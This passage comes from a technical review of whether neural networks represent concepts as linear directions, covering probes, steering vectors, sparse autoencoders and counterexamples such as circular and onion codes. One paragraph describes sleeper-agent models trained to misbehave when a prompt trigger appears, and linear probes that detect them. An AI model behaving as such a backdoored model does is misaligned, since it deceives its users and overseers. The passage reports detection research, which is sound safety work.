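Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on a small classification problem like this one turns Δ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Every word pair has the same two contexts, so every Δ turns towards the same direction. For example, if f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1), each Δ ends up pointing along (1, −1) wherever it started. If the context vectors are also trained, and start out orthogonal and equal in length, their difference f₁ − f₀ also lines up with Δ.

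The proof covers only this part of training and only the last layer. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the difference vectors for one concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the directions between sentences and their translations with the directions between word pairs for 27 concepts. Matching concepts were better aligned than mismatched ones, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations.

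A real model has more concepts than dimensions, so it cannot represent them all equally well. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a rule for which ones are favoured. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for language models and penalises a model for giving the true next token a low probability. The theory assumes a fixed dictionary of interactions, such as the product x1x2, and a bottleneck with few dimensions. Training then favours the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the interactions are orthogonal, it favours those with the highest product of commonness and usefulness. In general, the theory identifies only a subspace and does not single out any individual named feature within it. The predicted directions were the most linearly readable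 in synthetic data, trained transformers and pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective for steering.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for facts. Linear maps for factual relations formed during training once the relevant terms had passed a predictable frequency. This is a correlation, and the paper leaves open whether common relations are more linear or just easier to find with current methods. If the pattern holds, concepts that are rare or of little use for predicting the next word are the least likely to be represented by a direction, however much they matter to the people inspecting the model.

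All of these accounts leave out how linear structure develops over the course of training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve a small case exactly. Their network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, and its inputs vary in shape and colour. Let u_red be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue. The cosine between them, α, is 1 if shape has the same direction in both colours. The two differences share a component, the effect of shape, and have opposite signs on another, the interaction of shape and colour, which is XOR again. If these components are orthogonal and ν is the squared length of the interaction divided by that of the shared effect, then

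α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

Yang and colleagues prove that α ends training at

α_end = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x and ν_y are the same ratio in the inputs and in the training targets. If the targets simply state shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1 regardless of the inputs. With ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04 it ends at 0.67. Depth helps if the targets are more linear in this sense than the inputs. With four hidden layers instead of one, α in the last of them ends at 0.86 in the same example. Starting from small weights also matters, because α then comes close to 1 and can stay there for a very long time, even if it would eventually fall.

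To get exact solutions, Yang and colleagues assume that the output weights are optimal at every moment and that the data are symmetric in the two concepts. Small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes still behaved as predicted when the researchers changed the depth and initial weights. Their results for nonlinear networks are less favourable to linear structure. They prove that, in very wide networks with either of two families of nonlinear function, applying the function never increases the size of α and generally reduces it. When they switched off the nonlinear function in one MLP block of the language model Gemma 4 E2B, α rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, and the accuracy of transferred probes improved by about one percentage point on average. However, this changes the network, so a direction found in the altered version still needs to be checked against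 the original.

These theories support premise 1 but weaken the case for acting on it. If ordinary training already provides directions for the common concepts that the network's linear readers need, extra pressure towards linearity will mostly affect other concepts. The network may use some of these in nonlinear form, as it perhaps does with chief executives, and giving them directions could help an observer. It may not use others at all, and premise 1 gives no reason to want directions for those.

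### Premise 2: a weak reader credits the representation

A deep network used as a probe could learn to parse a sentence from its words alone, so its success on a language model's activations would be poor evidence that the model had done any parsing. Hewitt and Manning (2019) recovered distances in parse trees with a linear probe, and Lee and colleagues explain that the restriction to linear functions was meant to stop the probe from learning to parse. In the XOR example, if a linear probe succeeds on a later activation, some earlier part of the network has done the nonlinear step.

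This is the most secure of the premises, but the representation can earn the credit cheaply, since a large enough set of random features also lets a linear probe succeed. Success in one context may also fail to carry over to another. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for this. If a researcher fits a shape probe on red objects only, recentres its threshold for blue objects and tests it on them, the error is approximately

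error ≈ Φ(−α·‖u_blue‖/(2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue objects' scores. Suppose that ‖u_blue‖ is 4σ. The error is then 2 per cent if α is 1, 16 per cent if α is 0.5, and 50 per cent, or pure guessing, if α is 0. The probe could have a perfect score on red objects in all of these cases. So what deserves credit for "shape" is a representation on which the probe still works after a change of colour, and an accuracy figure from a single dataset can't establish that.

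### Premise 3: concepts that add can be handled one at a time

If an activation is a sum of concept vectors, swapping one vector for another leaves the other terms unchanged. The swap can still change the scores for other concepts, because each score is computed from the whole sum. In the earlier example, adding the gender vector also raised the language score because the two vectors weren't orthogonal. The premise therefore requires either concept directions that don't interfere or edits that correct for the interference.

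Jiang and colleagues give some reason to expect this. In their model, two concepts have orthogonal directions if no chain of dependencies connects them and each concept has the same direction among contexts as among tokens. In LLaMA-2, word-pair differences for unrelated concepts were nearly orthogonal. They caution that real language models can violate the theorem's conditions, and near-orthogonality is weak evidence in any case.

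The best-known attempt at a correction is Park and colleagues' causal inner product, which rescales the space so that separable concepts become orthogonal. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether it helps transfer concepts between languages, using 17 models and four language pairs. They compared it with a control that kept its spectrum (the amounts by which it stretches and shrinks the space) but randomised the rest. The two were indistinguishable (p = 0.95), so any benefit of the rescaling seems to come from evening out the variances rather than from capturing causal structure. This is evidence only against using this correction to transfer concepts between languages, and other ways of separating concepts may do better.

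Sums can also hold for some concepts and not others. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75 per cent of analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to what" by adding the difference between two words' vectors to a third. Lee and colleagues report that it solved fewer than 30 per cent of a larger and more varied set. Premise 3 is best read as a claim about particular concepts in a particular model, which should be checked for each. Even where it holds, an edit that changes exactly one reading may not change the network's behaviour as intended.

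### From linear structure to transparency

Suppose a network satisfies all three premises: its concepts have directions, simple probes can find them, and editing one concept does not change the others. There are still reasons to doubt that people would understand the network.

A linear readout doesn't explain the nonlinear computation that produced it. In Othello, for example, a move flips every enemy stone that it traps in a line between two of the player's own, and finding those stones takes a nonlinear calculation. The successful Othello probes, which tell "mine" from "yours", read out the result of that calculation but don't show how the network carries it out. They show a researcher where to look, but not whether the network applies the rule itself or a shortcut that fails on unusual boards.

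The best reply is that readable activations divide a long computation into short ones. If the concepts are readable both before and after a layer, the researcher only has to explain what that layer does. There is some evidence that networks progress gradually. *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization* (2026) argues that deep networks learn to transform their representations, layer by layer, towards a form in which the target is a linear function of the representation. For deep linear networks, Yang and colleagues prove that the inverse hyperbolic tangent of α moves in equal steps from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer. This reply answers much of the objection, but a single MLP block in a large model still contains thousands of nonlinear units, and naming the block's inputs and outputs doesn't simplify the computation between them.

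A second difficulty is that a direction need not match any human concept. Probes don't expose this problem, because the researcher chooses a concept first and then trains the probe to find a direction for it. A researcher who starts from directions instead has infinitely many to consider, and most have no name. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* adds to the difficulty, since its general result identifies only a subspace and not the directions within it. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1), so identifying the plane doesn't determine which pair to name.

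Sparsity offers a way to choose a dictionary, the set of directions used to describe activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes exact linear storage, in which every activation equals Az, where A contains M directions and z has at most K nonzero strengths, none of them negative. The main theorem is that, if this dictionary is well behaved, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly needs 2K directions for at least one input. For example, if a million directions suffice with 20 active at a time, a dictionary of 999,999 needs 40 for at least one input. The size of the dictionary is therefore a property of the representation, and the researcher can't choose it freely. Earlier work gives conditions under which data determine a dictionary of known size.

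This is a good answer to the objection that directions are arbitrary, but a weaker one to the objection that they lack human meaning, because the entries that describe a network's activations most compactly may be ones nobody has a word for. The theorem also assumes exact descriptions, whereas sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations only approximately.

### A network that is linear throughout

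If linear structure were enough for transparency, a network with no nonlinear functions should be the most transparent of all. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse such networks completely for the case of two layers:

h = W₁x and output = W₂h

Many pairs of weight matrices compute the same function, because W₂ can undo any invertible change of coordinates in h. h can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels it.

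The result can be misleading. Suppose the input is (x1, x2) and the task is to output x1. One solution has the activation (x1, 0) and output weights (1, 0). Another has the activation (x1 + 3·x2, x2) and output weights (1, −3), which give (x1 + 3·x2) − 3·x2 = x1.

| Input | Output of both networks | Activation in the plain network | Activation in the cancelling network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (4, 1) |
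| (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (−2, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (2, 1) |

In the plain network, the two inputs with the same output have identical activations. In the cancelling network, their activations have a cosine of −0.98, while those of the first and last inputs, whose outputs are opposite, have a cosine of 0.98. Someone comparing activations would conclude that the network sorts its inputs by x2, which has no effect on the output. A linear probe for x2 also scores perfectly. Ablation strengthens this mistaken impression, because setting the second entry to zero changes the outputs to 4, −2 and 2. The network does rely on that entry, but only to cancel x2.

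Braun and colleagues describe the entire set of such solutions. If the network only has to fit its training data, the activations can take almost any form, and the researchers demonstrate this by choosing weights that arrange them in the shape of an elephant. Requiring the overall map W₂W₁ to be as small as possible places no further limit on the activations for the training data. The activations become informative when the total squared size of either the weights, or the activations and output weights, is also minimised. The task and the inputs then determine all the similarities between activations, and only a rotation or reflection remains free.

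Common methods of comparing networks don't show which kind of solution each network uses. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, R² depended mainly on the types of solution and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. The researchers also let a network's weights drift among solutions with identical outputs, and a linear decoder fitted at the start soon became inaccurate.

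The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then altered its weights until the activations of 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still predicted the same label for every training image.

The natural reply is that nobody trains a network to draw elephants, and that ordinary training may avoid these solutions. Braun and colleagues supply an argument for this. They ask what happens to the expected error when random noise disturbs the network. Noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the overall function and is equal for the plain and the cancelling network. Noise in the weights, suitably scaled, adds an error that grows with

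‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the training inputs. For the three inputs in the table, this sum is 4 in the plain network and 37 in the cancelling one. A network that has to tolerate disturbances to its own weights will therefore tend towards activations that reflect the task. In the MNIST networks, padding the hidden layer with superfluous units likewise made accuracy fall faster under weight noise. Gradient descent is also thought to favour solutions with small weights, which would have a similar effect without any deliberate noise.

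The reply makes it plausible that activations in trained networks are usually more informative than the elephant example suggests. Linearity does not explain why, because the plain network and the cancelling network are equally linear and differ in the size of their weights and activations. A developer applying this result would penalise large weights or add noise to the weights during training, and neither method rewards a network for being linear.

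## Where linear structure is found in trained models, and where it is not

Theory predicts that models represent common and useful concepts as directions, and researchers have found many such directions in trained models, including ones for board squares, places, dates, political leanings and truthfulness. They have also found concepts represented as circles, helices and nested shells. Each result comes from a particular model, often one that developers have since replaced. Lee and colleagues warn that a finding in one model may not hold in another with different training data or a different architecture.

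Word-vector analogies are the oldest evidence on linear structure, and the results were mixed from early on. GloVe solved most of the analogies in one test but fewer than a third of those in BATS, a larger benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. How linear the word vectors looked depended heavily on which relations the test contained.

### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that reads an Othello game only as a list of moves and predicts a legal next move. In 2023 Li and colleagues reconstructed the board from its activations, but they needed nonlinear probes because linear ones struggled to tell black stones from white. The representation of the board looked nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Their linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth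 of the model's seven layers.

The relabelling worked because colour is an XOR of ownership and whose turn it is. A stone is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. A network that stores these two variables along two directions has enough information to determine colour, but a linear probe can't read colour from those directions. Ownership is also more useful for the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the stones are labelled "mine" and "yours".

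The case shows that a linear probe may fail because of the researcher's choice of variable. That possibility makes the strong hypothesis harder to refute than it looks, since a defender can blame any failure on a poor choice of variable.

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer Othello model on games of random legal moves and compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders at each layer. The probes became more accurate with depth. In layer 1, the autoencoder features that best predicted a square's state mostly concerned corners and edges, while in layers 2 and 4 more of them concerned the centre, where stones flip often. Du and colleagues conclude that autoencoders reveal structure that probes miss.

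That comparison uses two different measures. The autoencoder maps show how many entries predict a square with an AUROC above 0.7, while the probe maps show how many neurons have weights with a cosine above 0.2 with the probe. An AUROC of 0.7 is also a low threshold compared with a probe accuracy of 99 per cent. There is much better evidence that a direction exists for each square than that a sparse autoencoder finds it as a single entry.

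Du and colleagues also tested for a more strategic concept: whether a stone is safe from being flipped for the rest of the game. Across 104,000 positions, entries that predicted this with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4. The results varied between training runs of the autoencoder, and Du and colleagues accept that these entries may respond to simpler features, such as whether a stone is on a corner or edge.

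### Truth, places, dates and sleeper agents

In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, and the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. In 2025 Nguyen and Leng reported linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues reported them for political perspective, liberal or conservative, in three models with 7 billion parameters. The same year, Agarwal and colleagues tested hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, and found that probing and steering both worked best at the 15th of 28 layers.

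These studies may use the same word for different concepts. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender. Park and colleagues studied it through pairs such as "king" and "queen", while researchers at Anthropic used sentences about a nurse whose gender isn't specified. Finding a direction for one of these concepts is not evidence of a direction for the other.

A striking result for AI safety concerns sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to misbehave. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built a direction from a few generic contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the trigger. Projections onto this direction separated prompts on which the model would misbehave from the rest with an AUROC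 above 99 per cent.

The result shows that a direction found using one kind of text can also apply to a very different kind. But the researchers had trained these models to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, which may have made the distinction unusually prominent in the activations. A model that learned to deceive people during ordinary training might not represent the distinction as clearly.

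### Parents and children in a hierarchy

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether linear maps can recover hierarchies, such as Osaka in Japan, Japan in Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia in Asia. They gave a model a prompt such as "Osaka is part of" and approximated the step from the child's activation s to the parent's activation o, taken at another layer, by

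o ≈ Ws + b

where W is the average matrix of derivatives over the training examples. They fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Running the map backwards with an approximate inverse W† gives a direction for each parent:

v = W†(o − b)

averaged over examples and scaled to length 1. To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose v has the largest dot product with the child's activation. The test used branches of the hierarchy that were absent from training. For locations, for instance, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

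They also tried to change the model's answer. To make the model place Paris in Germany, they subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris" at every layer and added the direction for Germany. They counted this as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table gives the range across four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3.

| Domain | Share of correct parents | Share of successful interventions |
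|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70–0.77 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Research topics | 0.53–0.69 | 0.12–0.19 |
| People | 0.85–0.92 | 0.25–0.69 |
| Organisations | 0.90–0.98 | 0.46–0.75 |
| Organisms | 0.75–0.90 | 0.12–0.65 |

The maps were more accurate than simpler methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps had accuracies of 0.52 to 0.93, compared with 0.29 to 0.47 for using the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's direction. In one error, the model's activations correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish.

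Sakata and colleagues call these representations highly interpretable, which seems too strong given the intervention results. The criterion for success is lenient, since the new parent only has to overtake the old one and needn't become the model's answer. The tests also included only facts that the models already answered correctly. Even so, the intervention changed Qwen3 14B's prediction as intended in only 12 per cent of cases for organisms, although the model recovered their parents with an accuracy of 0.80. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear, but a poor choice of direction could also explain the low success rate.

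The results also support a weaker kind of linearity than one direction per concept. The relation "is part of" corresponds to a whole matrix, and performance peaked when the inverse map used 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000.

### Circles, helices and magnitudes

Periodic concepts are the clearest exceptions to the pattern of one direction per concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* counts a feature as multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into smaller features that vary independently or never occur together. The circular representations of days of the week and months of the year approximately met this test. When the researchers altered these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday, the answers changed accordingly, which suggests that the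 models use the circles for these tasks.

Numbers can combine a straight line with a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found such a spiral, or helix, for the numbers in two-digit additions in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. A simplified version gives the number n the activation

h_n = (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), n/10)

The last entry grows steadily with n, so a linear probe can recover the size of the number exactly. The other two entries trace a circle once every ten numbers, so together they give the last digit. Adding 10 to any number adds the same vector, (0, 0, 1). Adding 1 also rotates the first two entries by 36 degrees, and the vector needed to do that depends on the number. The representation is therefore linear for adding 10 but not for adding 1. Lei and Cooper (2025) reported a spiral representation of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, where properties likewise recur as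 atomic number increases.

Recurrent networks provide a different exception. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads a sequence one token at a time and stores everything it retains in a single vector, which it updates at each step. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to store and repeat sequences. They found that some of the networks distinguished positions by magnitude instead of direction, and called this an onion representation.

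Suppose a sequence contains three tokens, each a or b, and one entry of the activation records where b occurs. A b adds 1 to the entry if it comes first, 0.1 if second and 0.01 if third, so the sequence b, a, b gives 1.01. A threshold of 0.5 identifies the first token without error. For the second token, the entry is 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 if it is b, and 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 if it is a. These values interleave, so the AUROC is only 0.75, and for the third token it is 0.63. A nonlinear decoder can still recover the whole sequence by identifying the first token, subtracting its contribution and repeating this for the next.

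The onion code is clearer evidence against the strong hypothesis than the circles are, because a probe can pick out any weekday on a circle but can't reliably read the inner layers of the onion. However, the onion code was found in small recurrent networks. A transformer can access earlier tokens through attention, so it doesn't have to pack as much of a sequence into one vector.

### When steering along a direction fails

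Steering vectors often work on average but fail on individual prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering had a negligible effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2025 master's thesis by Joschka Braun (not the Braun of the elephant experiments), investigated why. The thesis, which became widely available in February 2026, used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

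The method takes a question and records the activation with an answer that shows the behaviour, h⁺, and with one that doesn't, h⁻. The steering vector s is the average of the differences:

δ_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ and s = average of δ_i

Braun found two geometric measurements that predict how reliably s will work. One is the agreement between the differences, measured by the cosine between each δ_i and s. The other is how well the activations for the two kinds of answer separate when projected onto s. A common measure of this separation is the discriminability index,

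d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean projections of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Both measurements need only the training activations, so a developer can calculate them before trying to steer anything.

Agreement matters because very different sets of differences can have the same average. If one behaviour has the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), then s = (1, 0) and each cosine is 0.98. Adding s to an activation without the behaviour leaves it only 0.2 from its counterpart with the behaviour. If another behaviour has the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), s is still (1, 0), but each cosine is 0.45, and adding s only reduces the distance from 2.24 to 2. On the weekday circle, the seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so averaging them gives no steering vector.

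Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a fixed vector is too simple to approximate a representation that is often nonlinear. The correlations are consistent with this, but low agreement could have other causes. The two differences in the second example could come from two situations, with the behaviour represented linearly in each but along a different direction. A developer could then steer well with one vector per situation. This would work less well for a curved representation, because the differences would keep changing direction within each situation.

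Braun compared seven types of training prompt and found that they gave steering vectors with different directions but similar overall performance. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on how this model represents the behaviour, or on the questions in the dataset, than on the wording of the prompts. Even with a reliable vector, high steering strengths can degrade the text, and steering often works less well when the prompt differs from those used to make the vector.

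### Directions that change with context or training

Like the seven types of prompt, the hierarchies suggest that a concept's direction depends on context. When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map in one domain and applied it in another, it often still identified the correct parents, but interventions succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The subspaces the maps used also overlapped less between domains than within them. The hierarchy had a similar shape across domains, but the directions that changed the model's predictions were mostly not shared.

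Further training can also change a direction, though some methods assume that it doesn't. For example, before reinforcement learning, DiRL extracts a direction that separates reasoning from memorisation, then keeps it fixed throughout training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers, with a public version of the model after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rates each answer against others to the same question. The test used 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions.

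In both versions, a single direction separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.00, but the direction differed between versions. When the directions were calculated as differences between group averages, the cosine between the old and new ones averaged 0.45 across layers, with a minimum of 0.17 around the middle of the network. Directions from trained probes gave almost the same result.

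Part of this change may come from how the directions are estimated. In the original model, the difference of averages and the trained probe had a mean cosine of 0.85, falling to about 0.73 in the middle layers, although both separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly. The questions are easy to tell apart even without a language model, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.99. With so many cues available, many different directions can separate them. Nabi also studied only one retrained version, which someone else had produced.

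An old direction can still work even if it has a low cosine with the new best direction. Suppose that two groups of activations have the same spread σ in every direction and that their averages are 10σ apart. A direction with a cosine of 0.45 to the best one still separates the averages by 4.5σ, for an AUROC of 0.999. If the averages are only 3σ apart, the best direction has an AUROC of 0.98 and the old one has 0.83. To know whether a probe still works after further training, one therefore has to test the old probe on the new activations, because a new probe that works shows only that the information is still there.

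### How common each kind is

Lee and colleagues list the empirical cases in a table of 18 rows, organised by study and type of representation. Twelve rows contain linear representations, and five contain other shapes: the onion, the weekday and month circles, the two spirals, and a "centroid affinity" representation of handwritten digits and the token "an". The last row contains the rare factual relations for which the researchers found no linear representation, such as that between companies and their chief executives.

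The survey does not show that two-thirds of concepts are linear, because a row can cover one concept or many, and the survey includes only work that its authors framed around the hypothesis. Researchers also mostly use linear tools, which find linear structure more easily than other kinds. Some bias runs the other way, because a counterexample is easier to publish than another linear direction, and periodic concepts are an obvious place to look for counterexamples.

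The studies in these rows also test different properties. Most of the linear results show that a probe or a steering vector worked. The circles count as nonlinear because one direction isn't enough to describe them, but a probe would still detect a weekday represented on a circle. The results can therefore all be correct.

Directions are common for properties that are present or absent, or that come in degrees, such as sentiment, refusal and latitude. Four of the five rows with other shapes concern positions, calendar dates, numbers and chemical elements, which repeat or come in sequence. We would roughly expect this if representations follow the structure of the concept. The days of the week form a cycle, for example, so a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent.

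In the survey, researchers most often found other shapes at the last layer, the one the theory covers. Lee and colleagues treat this mismatch as an open problem.

Statistical tests avoid relying on selected examples, but there are few of them. Guo and colleagues (2025) shuffled the labels for attributes such as gender, age and occupation, and found that embeddings showed more linear structure with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. Reizinger and colleagues (2025) predicted attributes of photographs, such as the size or position of an object, from two vision networks at rates well above chance. Both results show that the linear structure in these data is not due to chance. They don't show that a linear description is the best one, because ruling out chance doesn't rule out other kinds of structure.

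### Whether curves are made of linear features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, from October 2026, offers a reply to the curved cases. Its assumption of exact linear storage doesn't rule out curves, because the strengths of the features can vary together. Take four features whose strengths depend on an angle θ:

z(θ) = (relu(cos θ), relu(sin θ), relu(−cos θ), relu(−sin θ))

where relu again replaces negative values with 0. At most two features are active at any angle. Give each one its own direction, at right angles to the others. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the activation traces a closed loop in four dimensions. The difference between the first and third strengths is cos θ, and the difference between the second and fourth is sin θ, so a suitable flat projection of the loop is a perfect circle. Someone who saw only the projection might take the circle for a single two-dimensional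 feature.

There is independent evidence that some such features exist. The theory predicts that a small dictionary will find the most common features and that larger dictionaries will find them too. The paper tested this with sparse autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, so matches were often approximate. About 70 per cent of the directions in 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

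The paper proposes a separate test for curves. If the features carry all the information, the curve should appear in their strengths alone, without their directions. The paper ran 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", through one of the embedding models and kept only the strengths of 12 entries related to months. The main components of these 12 numbers reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates. Eight colour entries did the same for 374 colours given as computer colour codes, and some of these entries also responded to colours in ordinary text and in paintings. The entries and colours were chosen in an exploratory way, so these results show that this can happen but don't estimate how often.

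The test is also too easy to pass, because a sparse autoencoder calculates its strengths from the activation and can reproduce a circle that was already there. Suppose the activation really is a single two-dimensional feature, (cos θ, sin θ). Four entries that measure it in both directions along each axis, and set negative values to zero, have exactly the strengths z(θ) above. The circle therefore appears in the strengths under either interpretation.

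A better test is to track the entries on a curve as the dictionary grows. If the curve is made of atomic features, the number found should level off, and other dictionaries should find the same ones at the same places. If the curve is the basic unit, it has no special points, so larger dictionaries should cut it into ever smaller pieces, and different training runs should cut it in different places. The matches between dictionaries don't settle this, because they cover all kinds of features together. Colours would make a fairer test than dates, because hue changes continuously, while the calendar has 12 named months whichever reading is right.

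Another check is to count dimensions. The theory requires any modest number of atomic directions to be linearly independent, so the directions for the 12 months can't all lie in one plane. If the activations for dates stay in a plane except for noise, the atomic reading is wrong for them. If they extend well beyond it, in a way that repeats across prompts, the circle may be only the most visible part of a larger arrangement. Gupta and colleagues found that activations move towards the centre when a sentence is split between two days, which also fits a mixture of features better than a ring of fixed radius. These checks would be most useful in the residual streams of language models such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the weekday circles were found. The paper's experiments cover only embedding models, and it names residual streams as a natural next step.

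## What a successful linear probe does and does not show

Much of the evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from linear probes. A high probe score is direct evidence only that a concept is decodable. Researchers have also treated it as evidence that the network uses the concept and that the concept dominates the representation, meaning that most of the variation in activations across inputs follows the concept.

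Suppose a network has the activation (10p, q, r) and outputs r, where p, q and r are independent and have the same variance. A linear probe decodes all three perfectly. Variance grows with the square of the scale, so p accounts for 100/102, or about 98 per cent, of the variance in the activations, although it has no effect on the output. The variable r determines the output but accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance. The three probe scores alone don't show which variable has the most variance or which one determines the output.

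A probe can succeed without showing that the network represents the property being probed. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for parts of speech may instead be detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task on its own, and researchers have found a way to check for this first.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For comparison, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's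 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it is much better at memorising. This supports the argument for weak probes. But the linear probe still got 71 per cent of the random tags right, so restricting a probe to linear functions doesn't prevent it from memorising.

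Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent compared with 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). A probe on an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings was almost as accurate as the one on the second layer (96.3 per cent), but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to recover there.

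Later work questioned what the subtraction means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks remove ambiguity. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has a single tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore most reliable for comparing probes on the same activations, and the comparison between ELMo's layers is less reliable.

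Researchers still use selectivity, and comparing it with other measures can be informative. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia language models. At 19 points in training, they measured how much of the gradient of the model's loss lay in the subspace the probe had found, and corrected this with a control task. The gradient shows which changes to the activations would most affect the loss. For parts of speech in the larger model, this alignment peaked early and then declined, but the probe's selectivity did not fall with it. Alignment first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. Alignment can decline while the model still uses a concept, because the gradient can be small along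 a direction that the model already handles well. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the concept.

### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context, and measured how well it could still predict them. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps:

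1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that the probe's weights no longer pick up anything.

The procedure stops when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. One control removes the same number of random directions, since any large change to the activations might harm the model. Another gives the true labels back to the model, with some further training, to check whether the loss of the property explains the damage. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly. (It could see the word it was predicting in this experiment, so the task was easy.)

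| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Words correct without the property (%) | Words correct without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
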